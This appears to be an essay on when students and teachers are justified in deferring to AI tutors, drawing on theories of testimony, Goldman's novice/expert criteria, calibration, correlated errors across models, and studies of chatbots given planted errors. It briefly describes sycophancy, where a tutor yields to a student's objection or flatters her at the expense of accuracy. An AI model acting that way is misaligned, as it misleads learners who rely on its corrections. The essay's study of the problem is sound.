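# When students and teachers are justified in deferring to an AI tutor

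## Deference, testimony and calibration

An AI tutor is a conversational AI system that explains material to a learner, asks her questions about it or gives her feedback on her work. Some companies build such systems for schools, but many students use a general-purpose chatbot instead. The learner often accepts the system's answers without being able to check them, and teachers do something similar when they pass on AI feedback or set up a chatbot for a class. The question of when this is reasonable belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers studied a closely related question, when to trust what other people say, long before chatbots existed.

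For example, a thirteen-year-old pupil solving the inequality −3x > 12 divides both sides by −3 and writes x > −4. The tutor replies that the last line should be x < −4, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality sign. The correction is right, but she has never met the rule, can't see why it should hold, and doesn't know how to test it. She crosses out her line and writes the new one.

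Deference is believing something because a source says so, without settling it by one's own reasoning. A student defers to an AI tutor if she believes its correction because it came from the tutor. If she doubts the correction but copies it anyway because her homework is due in the morning, she relies on the tutor without deferring to it. Reliance is acting on or adopting a source's answer, whatever one believes about the source.

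Suppose instead that the tutor's message goes on to suggest trying x = 0. Zero is greater than −4, so by her line it ought to be a solution, yet putting it into the original inequality gives 0 > 12. Once she works this through and sees that her line was wrong, she is no longer deferring to the tutor on that point. If her teacher mentions the next day that the tutor malfunctioned all evening, she should drop any belief she held just because the tutor said so, but she can still reject her line because the substitution still works. Often, though, a student is partly convinced by an explanation and partly deferring. Trying zero refutes her line but does not prove that the sign always reverses, so if she accepts the general rule, she is still relying on the tutor for it.

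Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a larger phenomenon called belief offloading, in which people hand over to an AI system the work of forming and maintaining their beliefs, with effects on how they act and what else they believe. Accepting one corrected line of algebra hardly amounts to belief offloading, but relying on a tutor this way every evening for a year might.

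### Two views of testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one party tells another, in or out of court, when they consider it as a source of belief. Robin K. Hill, a computer scientist, points out in Communications of the ACM that teaching is testimony too, and that few people would want to reject it as a source of knowledge.

Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces the main dispute with an example. A stranger mentions that she grew up in Spokane, and her listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Non-reductionists, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, think he is justified in believing her, meaning that he has good enough grounds for the belief even if it turns out to be false. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think he should suspend belief until he has independent grounds for thinking she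 is sincere and competent.

Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle of 1993 is the best-known modern statement of the first view. Under this principle, a person may accept what someone presents to her as true, provided she understands it and has no stronger reason against it. Richard Foley similarly grants other people's opinions a "fundamental" authority, which does not depend on the hearer having information about those people's reliability. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suspects that Burge, Foley and C. A. J. Coady adopted these principles because they despaired of the alternative, which is to infer from one's own checks that people are generally reliable. No child, and probably no adult, has checked enough of what people say to make that inference.

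Burge also offers a positive argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* breaks into three steps. Intelligible speech or writing indicates thought, such thought indicates a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge calls the resulting right to believe an entitlement. The believer need not be able to state or even understand this entitlement, so the view suits children in classrooms.

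Reductionists ask for more, and Goldman thinks there may be more evidence to meet their demand than their opponents allow. A small child mostly hears adults talk about things in plain view, such as the cat or the toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker is looking at them. That might be decent evidence that people tend to talk about what they know. It would not easily apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot is not looking at anything.

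He does not press the point, because he is mainly interested in how much a hearer's evidence about the speaker matters on either view. His example is a driver who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver is justified in believing the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default principles also don't settle whom to believe when sources conflict. If the pupil's classmate insists that x > −4, a general permission to believe people covers the classmate too, and the pupil can't believe both answers. Goldman goes on to describe five kinds of evidence that a novice might gather in such a case. A novice here is someone who cannot use her own knowledge of a subject to judge claims about it.

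Under the Acceptance Principle, if it covers AI tutors at all, a pupil may believe a tutor's correction at once unless something counts against it, such as a wrong answer from the same tutor last week. A reductionist would first want evidence in its favour, which might be her teacher's recommendation or a run of earlier corrections that the answer key confirmed. The two views differ most on the first evening with a new tutor, when she has no evidence for or against its corrections.

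### Hardwig and blind trust

Expert testimony raises a further difficulty because the hearer often could not follow the evidence even if she saw it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a layperson who has not done the inquiry behind a claim, is not competent to do it, cannot assess the resulting evidence and perhaps cannot even understand it. Hardwig thinks she can still be justified in believing the claim if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Denying this would have the odd result that people's beliefs became less rational as their society learned more, since no one can check more than a small part of what a society knows. He concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself."

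Hardwig is now remembered for claiming that a layperson's trust in an expert is blind. The word comes from his 1991 paper, which first has "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification. Goldman objects that blind trust sounds like trust without rational justification, and so like scepticism. His objection applies more to the word than to Hardwig's 1985 argument, in which the layperson is blind to the subject matter but is supposed to have reasons for trusting the expert. Hardwig admits, however, that a patient could catch only the more obvious quacks by asking questions, and that confirming a suspicion about a doctor would generally take a doctor's knowledge. A patient can ask other doctors, but then has to trust them too. Someone who has no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer at all.

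The pupil fits Hardwig's description of a layperson well enough, at least for this evening, but it is much less clear that the tutor fits his description of an expert. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out sustained inquiry, whether or not their conclusions are right, and a layperson's good reason for deferring is a reason to think the expert has done that inquiry. He also insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

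### How a language model produces an answer

Most current AI tutors use a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The system picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Developers first adjust the model to better predict enormous quantities of writing, then train it further to favour replies that human raters like. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that, even after this further training, any question put to the model is really a question about how a given fragment of text might continue.

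In the pupil's case, the fragment contains the tutor's standing instructions, the problem and her own working. A sentence about reversing the sign is a likely continuation because many textbooks and worked solutions contain one, and it is also true. The method produces fluent text, but that text is correct only if the likely continuation is true. For a standard rule of school algebra it nearly always is, and a strong current model will seldom get this step wrong. The likely continuation is more often false when a problem has an unusual twist, when the system has misread a photograph of the pupil's handwriting, or when she argues for her mistake and agreement becomes the likelier reply. The last of these is an instance of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers reduce such errors by having the model write out intermediate steps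 or use a calculator, but the errors that remain can be worded as confidently as correct answers.

People disagree about how much of this counts as reasoning. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that model outputs can be coherent, persuasive and often correct even though the system forms no beliefs, weighs no evidence and has nothing at stake. On this view, the user has to evaluate the outputs and can easily skip that step. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disagreement between people who credit the models with human-like capacities and people who see shallow pattern matching to older disputes about the nature of language and thought. A pupil deciding whether to defer does not have to wait for this disagreement to be settled, because a system could lack beliefs and still be right about inequalities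 99 times in 100.

It does, however, determine whether Hardwig's formula applies to her as it stands. If the tutor has no reasons, the chain has to end with the people who wrote the textbooks and worked solutions in the training data, who did have reasons. Hill similarly suggests in Communications of the ACM that a user can at least learn from a chatbot's response what a lot of people say on a topic. The chain is weak, though, because none of those people has seen this pupil's working or vouched for this particular correction.

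### Whether an AI tutor gives testimony

Most philosophers who have written on testimony would deny that an AI tutor's messages to a pupil count as testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) groups their reasons under three headings. A testifier intends to tell someone something, and answers for its truth, whereas people who get a false result from a computer blame the programmer or their own use of the program. A testifier is also someone a hearer can trust in the full sense, so that a breach of trust is a betrayal and not just a disappointment. On this view the tutor's message is closer to a recorded announcement on a station platform, which Elizabeth Fricker calls "fake testimony." Fricker grants that discovering the announcement is automatic doesn't take away a traveller's grounds for believing it.

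Freiman argues that a chatbot's message doesn't fit well with accounts of instrument readings either, because those accounts deal with signs and indicators, while a chatbot produces sentences. He therefore proposed a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs people form from natural-language statements with a non-human source. His later term "AI-testimony" covers a message that states or implies a proposition, that an AI generates and delivers with no other person directly involved, and that the hearer experiences much like a person's words. Questions of trust and responsibility then concern the people and institutions behind the system.

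Any view on which the tutor is not a speaker also weakens the pupil's default permission to believe it. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) separates two things a hearer relies on in Burge's account, her own understanding of the message and the rationality of its source. A pupil can understand a chatbot as well as she understands a teacher, but whether the chatbot is a rational source is in dispute. Graham explains that an entitlement, for Burge, requires reliability in the conditions in which people acquired the relevant ability. It can survive a change in those conditions as long as the hearer has no reason to suspect the change. People acquired their ability to understand speech among other people, so a pupil who knows she is typing to a machine arguably does have a reason to suspect it. She would then need evidence that the tutor is reliable, much as she would with an unfamiliar measuring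 device. That evidence has to be fairly specific to the kind of question she is asking, because a tutor that is dependable on inequalities may be poor at checking geometry proofs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, an AI tutor doesn't tell a pupil anything, although its output might still be as useful to her as a reading on a dial. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, defends the opposing view that AI can give testimony, and considers an intermediate category of "quasi-testimony" unnecessary.

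*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis (Bell, 2026), tries to avoid the dispute. Bell accepts that present systems probably lack the mental states that testimony requires, but doubts that new categories help anyone decide what to believe. New definitions can also leave out cases they were meant to cover. In one example, a student generates several essays with language models and picks one to submit. Her professor recognizes the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. It may not count as AI-testimony in Freiman's sense, because a person chose it.

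Bell proposes modelling the AI as a human testifier and seeing which conclusions carry over. He borrows his test from Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. A conclusion carries over only if the two cases share observable features, those features are what support it in the human case, and no known difference breaks the connection. People choose between human experts by looking at past accuracy, agreement among experts and signs of bias. These bear on whether a source is likely to be right and don't require it to have intentions, so a pupil may also consider them when judging an AI tutor. But she is not justified in trusting the tutor because it seems sincere or because she thinks it would be ashamed to mislead a child. Bell concedes that the model helps less when the answer depends on how developers built and trained the system.

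His worked example is Amber Ross's 2024 argument about opaque AI, systems whose route to an answer nobody can follow. Ross's adaptation of Hardwig's conditions requires, at a minimum, that neither people nor transparent programs have done the task on the scale required, that transparent programs cannot in practice do it, and that no one can explain the opaque system satisfactorily in the time available. School algebra would fail this test, since teachers correct such lines every day and ordinary algebra software solves inequalities by explicit rules. But Ross was writing about settings such as medical diagnosis, and the conditions make more sense as a demand on whoever chooses the system than on a pupil who, at nine in the evening, has only the tutor to consult. A school could fairly ask why it needs a language model to check a step that a rule-based program can check.

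### Calibration and calibrated reliance

If she needs evidence of reliability, she could look at the confidence that a tutor expresses. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) treats a model's degree of belief as a probability and examines how it shifts with the evidence in the prompt. The models were confident and accurate when the evidence fit the question, and their confidence was low when the evidence was irrelevant. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish that the numbers mean what they appear to mean.

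An AI tutor needs to be calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a tutor gives 100 answers with 80% confidence. If 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it differs from calibration. A tutor that is right 95 times in 100 but states 70% confidence is badly calibrated, yet it is much more useful than a perfectly calibrated tutor that is right half the time and always states 50%. Two tutors can also be equally accurate and equally well calibrated but differ in how useful they are to a learner. Suppose both get 80 of 100 answers right. The first states 80% confidence in every answer, so a pupil can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The second states 98% confidence in 50 answers,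 of which 49 are right, and 62% in the other 50, of which 31 are right. A pupil using the second tutor could accept the 98% answers, with only one error among them, and check the rest.

Calibrated reliance, which is a fact about the pupil and not the tutor, means accepting a source's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. If 80 of a tutor's 100 answers are correct, a pupil who accepts them all accepts 20 errors, however honest the tutor's confidence percentages were. A pupil who never believes a chatbot avoids those errors but also rejects 80 correct answers. Calibrated reliance also differs from justification, because it depends on whether the answers are right. Hardwig grants that a layperson can have good reasons for believing something false, and a pupil who accepts a rare error from a tutor with an excellent record may be in that position.

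"Calibration" also has an older meaning in this literature that is easy to confuse with the others. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman discusses, uses the word for the way a scientist gauges a colleague's authority by comparing the colleague's views with his own. The pupil can't do this because she has no views about negative divisors to compare with the tutor's. She can't measure the tutor's calibration in the statistical sense either, since that takes many answers and someone other than the tutor to mark them, and she has only one corrected line.

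## Judging an AI tutor without knowing the subject

A pupil who cannot check a tutor's correction may still be able to check something about the tutor. Goldman asks how a novice could be justified in believing one apparent expert over another without first becoming an expert. The pupil faces this problem when a classmate contradicts the tutor, but when she has only the tutor, she just has to decide whether to believe it. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall 2026), a master's thesis in philosophy, applies Goldman's kinds of evidence to the simpler question of whether to believe a language model.

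### What makes a source an expert

Goldman defines an expert in a domain as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and who can use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. An expert also needs a substantial body of truths, so someone who only avoids a few common errors in a domain where nearly everyone is badly mistaken isn't an expert. Goldman allows a weaker sense of the word for people who know all the evidence and arguments in a field but draw mostly wrong conclusions from them.

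This definition suits an AI tutor better than Hardwig's, which requires sustained inquiry. If we count the tutor's answers instead of its beliefs, it is an expert on linear inequalities as long as it solves them correctly often enough, including ones that are new to it. DuVall concludes that language models can qualify as experts, but that this has to be established separately for each model in each domain. A model's skill in organic chemistry is no reason to trust it on combinatorics.

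The pupil can't apply this definition directly, because she would need to know which of the tutor's answers are true. She also can't judge the tutor by her own opinions about the subject, because she is a novice and can't rely on them. For example, she thought that x > −4, so if she had judged tutors by whether they agreed with her, she would have rejected the one that was right.

A pupil who doesn't know the subject has to start from statements she can check. Goldman calls these exoteric, and he calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true. The pupil can check that 0 is not greater than 12, so that statement is exoteric for her. The rule about reversing the inequality sign is esoteric for her, although she understands every word of it. A remark about order-reversing functions would be esoteric in a further way, because she wouldn't know what it meant. A statement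 can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, only someone with astronomical training could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there will be able to tell on the day.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

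### The tutor's arguments

An argument can directly justify a novice in believing its conclusion if she can check the premises and see that they support it. A pupil who is told to try x = 0 can do this, so she doesn't need to defer to the tutor on that point. More often, there is at least one step the novice can't check.

Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, she may infer that the first knows more, even though she can't tell whether the answers are sound. He regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

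A pupil could easily run this test on an AI tutor by asking "why?" five times or demanding a second method. DuVall argues that the test reveals little, because a language model can answer any objection fluently whether or not a good answer exists. A teacher who ran out of good answers would probably hesitate or admit it, so a teacher's ready answers carry some information.

Confident technical prose is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, points out that people usually pick up the vocabulary of a subject while learning its content, so someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. A model trained on enormous amounts of expert writing can use the vocabulary whether or not a particular answer is right. Magnus thinks readers can still reject answers that are implausible. When he asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis,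 it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that the last two names don't match.

A pupil who doesn't know the subject does better to look for steps she can check than to judge how well the tutor argues. Substituting a number to test a rule helps her more than reading three more paragraphs about it. Whether learners catch errors in fluent explanations is a separate question, which experimenters have tested by planting errors in them.

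### Ten answers that agree

She could also ask a second chatbot, or ask the same one ten times, and see whether the answers agree. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's acceptance of a chatbot's answer depended heavily on whether it agreed with another AI model and with their own knowledge.

Goldman's counterexample is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. He proves the point with Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should move a belief. Let H be the claim that x < −4 is the right answer. When tutor X asserts H, the pupil should multiply her odds on H by

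P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false).

If tutor Y then asserts H as well, she should multiply them again by

P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y asserts H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector. Y can be one without always agreeing with X. If Y agreed with X only 40% of the time, whether X was right or wrong, its agreement would still add nothing.

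Suppose two tutors each get 90 of 100 true-or-false questions right. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, so when they agree they are right almost 99% of the time. If one is a copy of the other, they always agree and are right 90% of the time, the same as either tutor alone. If they share half their errors, they are both right on 85 questions, both wrong on 5 and split on 10, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. That is better than one tutor alone, but they share five times as many errors as a pupil who assumed they were independent would expect.

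Ten answers from one model are nearly copies of each other, because the model draws each one from the same probabilities. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, most of the ten may repeat it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from the same model match. He had open models answer each problem eight times. Some had a mode, which he could turn on or off, for reasoning at length before answering. On 500 competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller Qwen3 model matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on. The model also made far fewer errors with reasoning on, so a pupil should still prefer that mode, but asking again is less likely to expose the errors that remain.

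Errors by models from different companies are not independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models.

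Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in newer models. They had models judge which of two responses was better, then used the correlation between the models' errors to calculate how many independent judges the models were equivalent to. For n judges with an average error correlation of r, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Ten judges made from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one model alone.

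The formula measures lost statistical information, not the chance that an agreed answer is right. When three models that are each right 92% of the time agree about a school inequality, they are very probably right. But the pupil would be wrong to think that asking the second and third models had made an error much less likely.

The loss is even larger for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 30 rough estimates from different small models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. It also reports a correlation of 0.91 between repeated estimates from a single model, which would make 30 of those equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates.

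Nobody has fully explained why models share errors. Models learn from similar text and go through similar training, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. Some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a science question on which every model answered D and the key listed B.

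Disagreement between two AI tutors is more useful to a pupil than agreement. In the example where the tutors share half their errors, agreement raises the chance that the first tutor is right from 90% to 94%, while disagreement lowers it to 50%. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) builds on this idea by using a second model to flag the first one's answer when it assigns the wording a low probability. A pupil can use a cruder version by asking two chatbots and taking the question to her teacher if their answers differ.

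For real corroboration, she needs a source that could have caught the error. Goldman says a second source can provide this by reaching its answer independently or by critically examining the first source's reasons before agreeing. An algebra program that follows explicit rules, a teacher working through the line and the pupil's own substitution all qualify. Magnus asks why anyone with access to such sources would also consult a chatbot. One answer is that the tutor can find the faulty line in her working, which a textbook can't do, and she can then confirm the rule in the textbook.

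### Approval and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners give a degree to someone they believe has mastered the methods and facts they themselves accept. An AI tutor has no degree, and DuVall notes that experts can approve it only by checking what it produces.

A school's choice of tutor, a high app store rating or an advertised exam score could each mislead a pupil. The school may have compared prices and privacy terms without testing the tutor's algebra, and the app's reviewers may be novices too. A model that passes an algebra exam might still be unable to read a minus sign in a photograph of someone's homework, though a person who passed the same exam almost certainly could. A pupil has much better reason to trust a message that a teacher has read and approved before she sees it.

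A novice can often find out whether an expert has a reason to mislead without knowing any mathematics. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Other things being equal, a novice is justified in preferring an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does.

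An AI company has no stake in whether x is less than −4, but it may well have one in whether the pupil enjoys the conversation and comes back. Training on human ratings can also favour agreeable replies. She therefore has reason to discount praise and to be careful when the tutor gives way after she objects. She also has reason to give a little more weight to the message she received, because it told her she was wrong. To get an answer that her own view has not influenced, she can start a new conversation and pose the problem without showing her working.

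Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because then the novice can't find an unbiased expert to compare with the others. If competing companies all train their models to please users, comparing their chatbots may not reveal this bias.

### Track record

Goldman thinks that an expert's past performance may be the novice's best evidence. To score past answers, the novice has to know the right ones, and she can often learn these later, when esoteric statements (which only experts can assess) become exoteric (so that novices can assess them too). For example, someone who cannot say what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it works again after the repair. If a mechanic succeeds repeatedly, and there were many possible repairs to choose from, luck is a poor explanation.

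School mathematics gives a pupil many chances to check an AI tutor. She can write down its corrections and compare them the next day with the answer key or her teacher's marking. She is unlikely to mistake guessing for skill, because an inequality has many possible wrong answers. But a short record is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tutor that gets 14% of such problems wrong would still get 20 in a row right about one time in 20. To rule out a 5% error rate with the same confidence, she would need about 60 correct answers in a row.

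The track record also has to cover the kind of answer and the topic for which the user is relying on the tutor. An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but not whether the explanation is. Magnus found that reliability can also drop abruptly from one topic to the next. ChatGPT 3.5 often described inductive risk well, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then misdescribed the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, whose name appears in only a handful of papers. A user who knew the first topic and tested the chatbot on it would have trusted it too much on the second. This danger is smaller with standard school algebra.

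Updates can make a tutor's record out of date. Goldman lets a novice extend her trust from a proven expert to the people that expert trained. She has less reason to extend it from last term's version of a tutor to this term's, because the company may have changed the model, its instructions or both without telling her. Experiments have directly tested whether people adjust their trust when they see an adviser's record.

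### Whether chatbots are a special case

Magnus doubts that any familiar way of judging a source is adequate for chatbots. Besides authority and plausible style, he considers plausible content, testing a source on what one already knows, and comparing several sources. He finds that all of these methods fail to some degree with chatbots.

His deepest objection, which concerns authority, is that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world, so it can't care whether its output is true. He calls that output bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without concern for truth. A language model trained on everything people have written about chess might play decently for a while, then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer, because everything else people say about chess influences its output along with the rules.

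Magnus considers a counterexample. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model of the same general type as ChatGPT on written records of the board game Othello, and found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. Magnus replies that their model was trained only on game records, whereas a chatbot's training text also covers the history of the game and Shakespeare's play. He argues that any representation of the board a chatbot has is therefore only part of its model of discourse, and that the wrong context can override it.

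Anyone who gives this reply has granted most of what the pupil needs, because we can measure how often the wrong context disrupts a model of inequalities. A tutor could be reliable without having beliefs or caring about truth.

Magnus's premise also describes 2026 models less well than the ones he tested. Developers now also train models in mathematics and programming by rewarding answers that pass a check for correctness. This ties the output to something besides what people tend to write, though it may not amount to concern for truth. Four fairly small open models with reasoning switched on got about 95–96% of Althoubi's competition problems right at the first attempt, and the leading models solve much harder mathematics. Many chatbots can also look things up. Magnus recalls that in 2023 ChatGPT told a lawyer that some invented court cases were in legal databases, which it could not search.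 DuVall describes GPT-5.2 searching the web for recent events and linking to what it found. A reader can follow a link to check whether the page supports the claim, though she still has to decide whether to trust the page.

Magnus is more convincing when he says that no single reliability figure can describe chatbots. Error rates vary with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study averaged 92% on one set of comparisons and 71% on another, which concerned the safety of responses. Error rates also vary with settings, so two classmates who use the same model may get help of different reliability. Across Althoubi's tests, a Qwen3 model got fewer than half its attempts right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on.

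But the pupil needs a figure for this version of the tutor, with these settings, on the kind of algebra she is learning, rather than one for chatbots in general. If she enters her work as photographs of handwriting, the figure should cover those too. Someone could measure that, although she could hardly do it alone.

### Whether using the cues takes expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a more general objection, which would apply even if all the experts were human. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are right, but argues that novices lack the expertise to use them well. To weigh agreement, for instance, a novice has to know whether the experts depend on one another too much. All scientists depend on colleagues to some extent, and how much is healthy differs from field to field. The evidence on language models supports this point. Researchers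 needed trusted answers and statistical estimates to find out how far the models' errors overlapped, and a pupil can't tell this from three matching replies.

Track records are similarly hard for a novice to judge. A driver can tell whether her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Levy compares novices who judge between experts to "epistemic trespassers", philosophers' term for experts who pronounce on fields outside their own. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable about epidemics, someone with no scientific training should not expect to do better by judging the epidemiologists.

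Levy argues that the criteria can extend trust but cannot create it. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, but someone who trusts a bad source will just as conscientiously trust the experts it recommends. Levy therefore wants to improve the conditions in which people trust. When buyers and sellers no longer knew each other personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and regulation helped them trust each other. He would like equivalents for knowledge that make reliable sources more visible and extend their reach. For AI tutors, this might mean independent tests, with errors reported by topic and version, and a notice to schools whenever the model changes.

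Levy grants that some records are plain enough for anyone to read, and the best reply starts there. He doesn't think this helps much, because people will already have used such a record to settle the dispute. That is plausible for disputes that have lasted years, such as those over climate change, where interested parties also work to confuse the public. It is much less plausible for a tutor that came out last month, whose record nobody has had time to compile. If 30 pupils each compare 20 of the tutor's corrections with an answer key, the class has 600 results, enough to notice an error rate of 1%.

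The pupil already trusts her teacher and her textbook, usually with good reason, and if they keep confirming the tutor's answers, she can extend that trust to the tutor. Levy's account permits this. His objection still applies where there is no answer key, as with feedback on an essay. It also applies to the quality of an explanation, because the pupil can use a key to confirm x < −4 but not to judge whether the tutor explained the rule well or gave away too much.

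### What students go by

Students also use cues not on Goldman's list. Feng, Tian and Zhao (2026), in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators*, gave a mathematics tutor to 12 Chinese junior-high pupils for 12 days and interviewed ten of them. The pupils were in the years leading up to the Zhongkao, the entrance exam for senior high school, and they judged the tutor largely by whether it kept to their curriculum. One stopped reading a solution when she saw it used high-school material. In an earlier round of testing, pupils lost confidence when the tutor used cotangents in one problem and vectors in another.

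Preferring solutions that use only methods taught in class makes sense for a student with an exam to pass, because markers may give no credit for steps outside the syllabus. A novice can apply this test, since she knows what her class has covered. But it is poor evidence that a solution is correct, because a wrong solution can use only familiar methods and a correct proof may use vectors, which she hasn't been taught. Familiar methods help mainly because she has some chance of checking the steps.

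Other habits in the study gave better evidence. One pupil said before the trial that she wanted to know whether a tool had read the relationships in a geometry diagram correctly before she spent time on its explanation. This is worth checking, because the tutor once solved question 4 on a worksheet when a pupil had tried to photograph question 5. Another pupil liked to look at the final answer first. When she had already worked the problem herself, a matching answer gave her independent support for her own, and she looked for her own mistake if the answers differed. A pupil who looks at the answer before trying the problem loses that independence.

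Students may use an AI tutor regardless of these cues. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some of which were deliberately wrong. The students said they trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI constantly despite distrusting it, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should."

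Eight volunteers describing their own habits can't show how common this is, and graduate students may differ from thirteen-year-olds. But Feng and colleagues heard something similar from a younger pupil, who feared her teacher would mock her for asking a dumb question. A student like this may rely on the tutor without deferring to it. She already knows it makes mistakes, so telling her may not change what she does. Pal and colleagues suggest the tutor could instead help her write a question for a teaching assistant, or post it anonymously to a class forum.

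## Chatbots with planted errors: what learners notice

Researchers testing whether learners catch a chatbot's mistakes need to know where the mistakes are, and the simplest way is to plant them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to give some wrong answers, and had 177 people study with it.

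### A statistics chatbot that was sometimes wrong

The learners were college students and other adults. They worked through practice problems in a setting much like a Coursera course, and could ask the chatbot as much or as little as they liked. The planted errors were specific factual mistakes about the topic a learner was studying. Learners could look up anything the chatbot told them in an online textbook or on the web. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for reports.

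Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from lead author Tiffany Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% probably understates how many noticed. But if many had quietly noticed and looked up the right answer, accuracy would not have fallen by half. The study was also quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Differences between the groups could explain some of the gap, though probably not 30 points of it.

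Interviews and surveys helped explain why so few learners used the textbook. Many saw no conflict between the chatbot's answer and what they already knew, so they decided they didn't need to check it. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially when the topic was new to them. Learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported more of its errors.

Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered accuracy most among women and among learners who knew little statistics beforehand. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced learners' self-efficacy (their belief in their own ability). A learner who follows a wrong explanation and then fails the problems may well conclude that she is bad at statistics.

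These learners had some reason to be cautious about believing the chatbot, because every message had a report button and they were paid to use it, which implied that errors were possible. They also had a textbook open. But they had little to help them tell which answers were wrong. Li suggests that instructors might keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test.

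### Learning from wrong feedback

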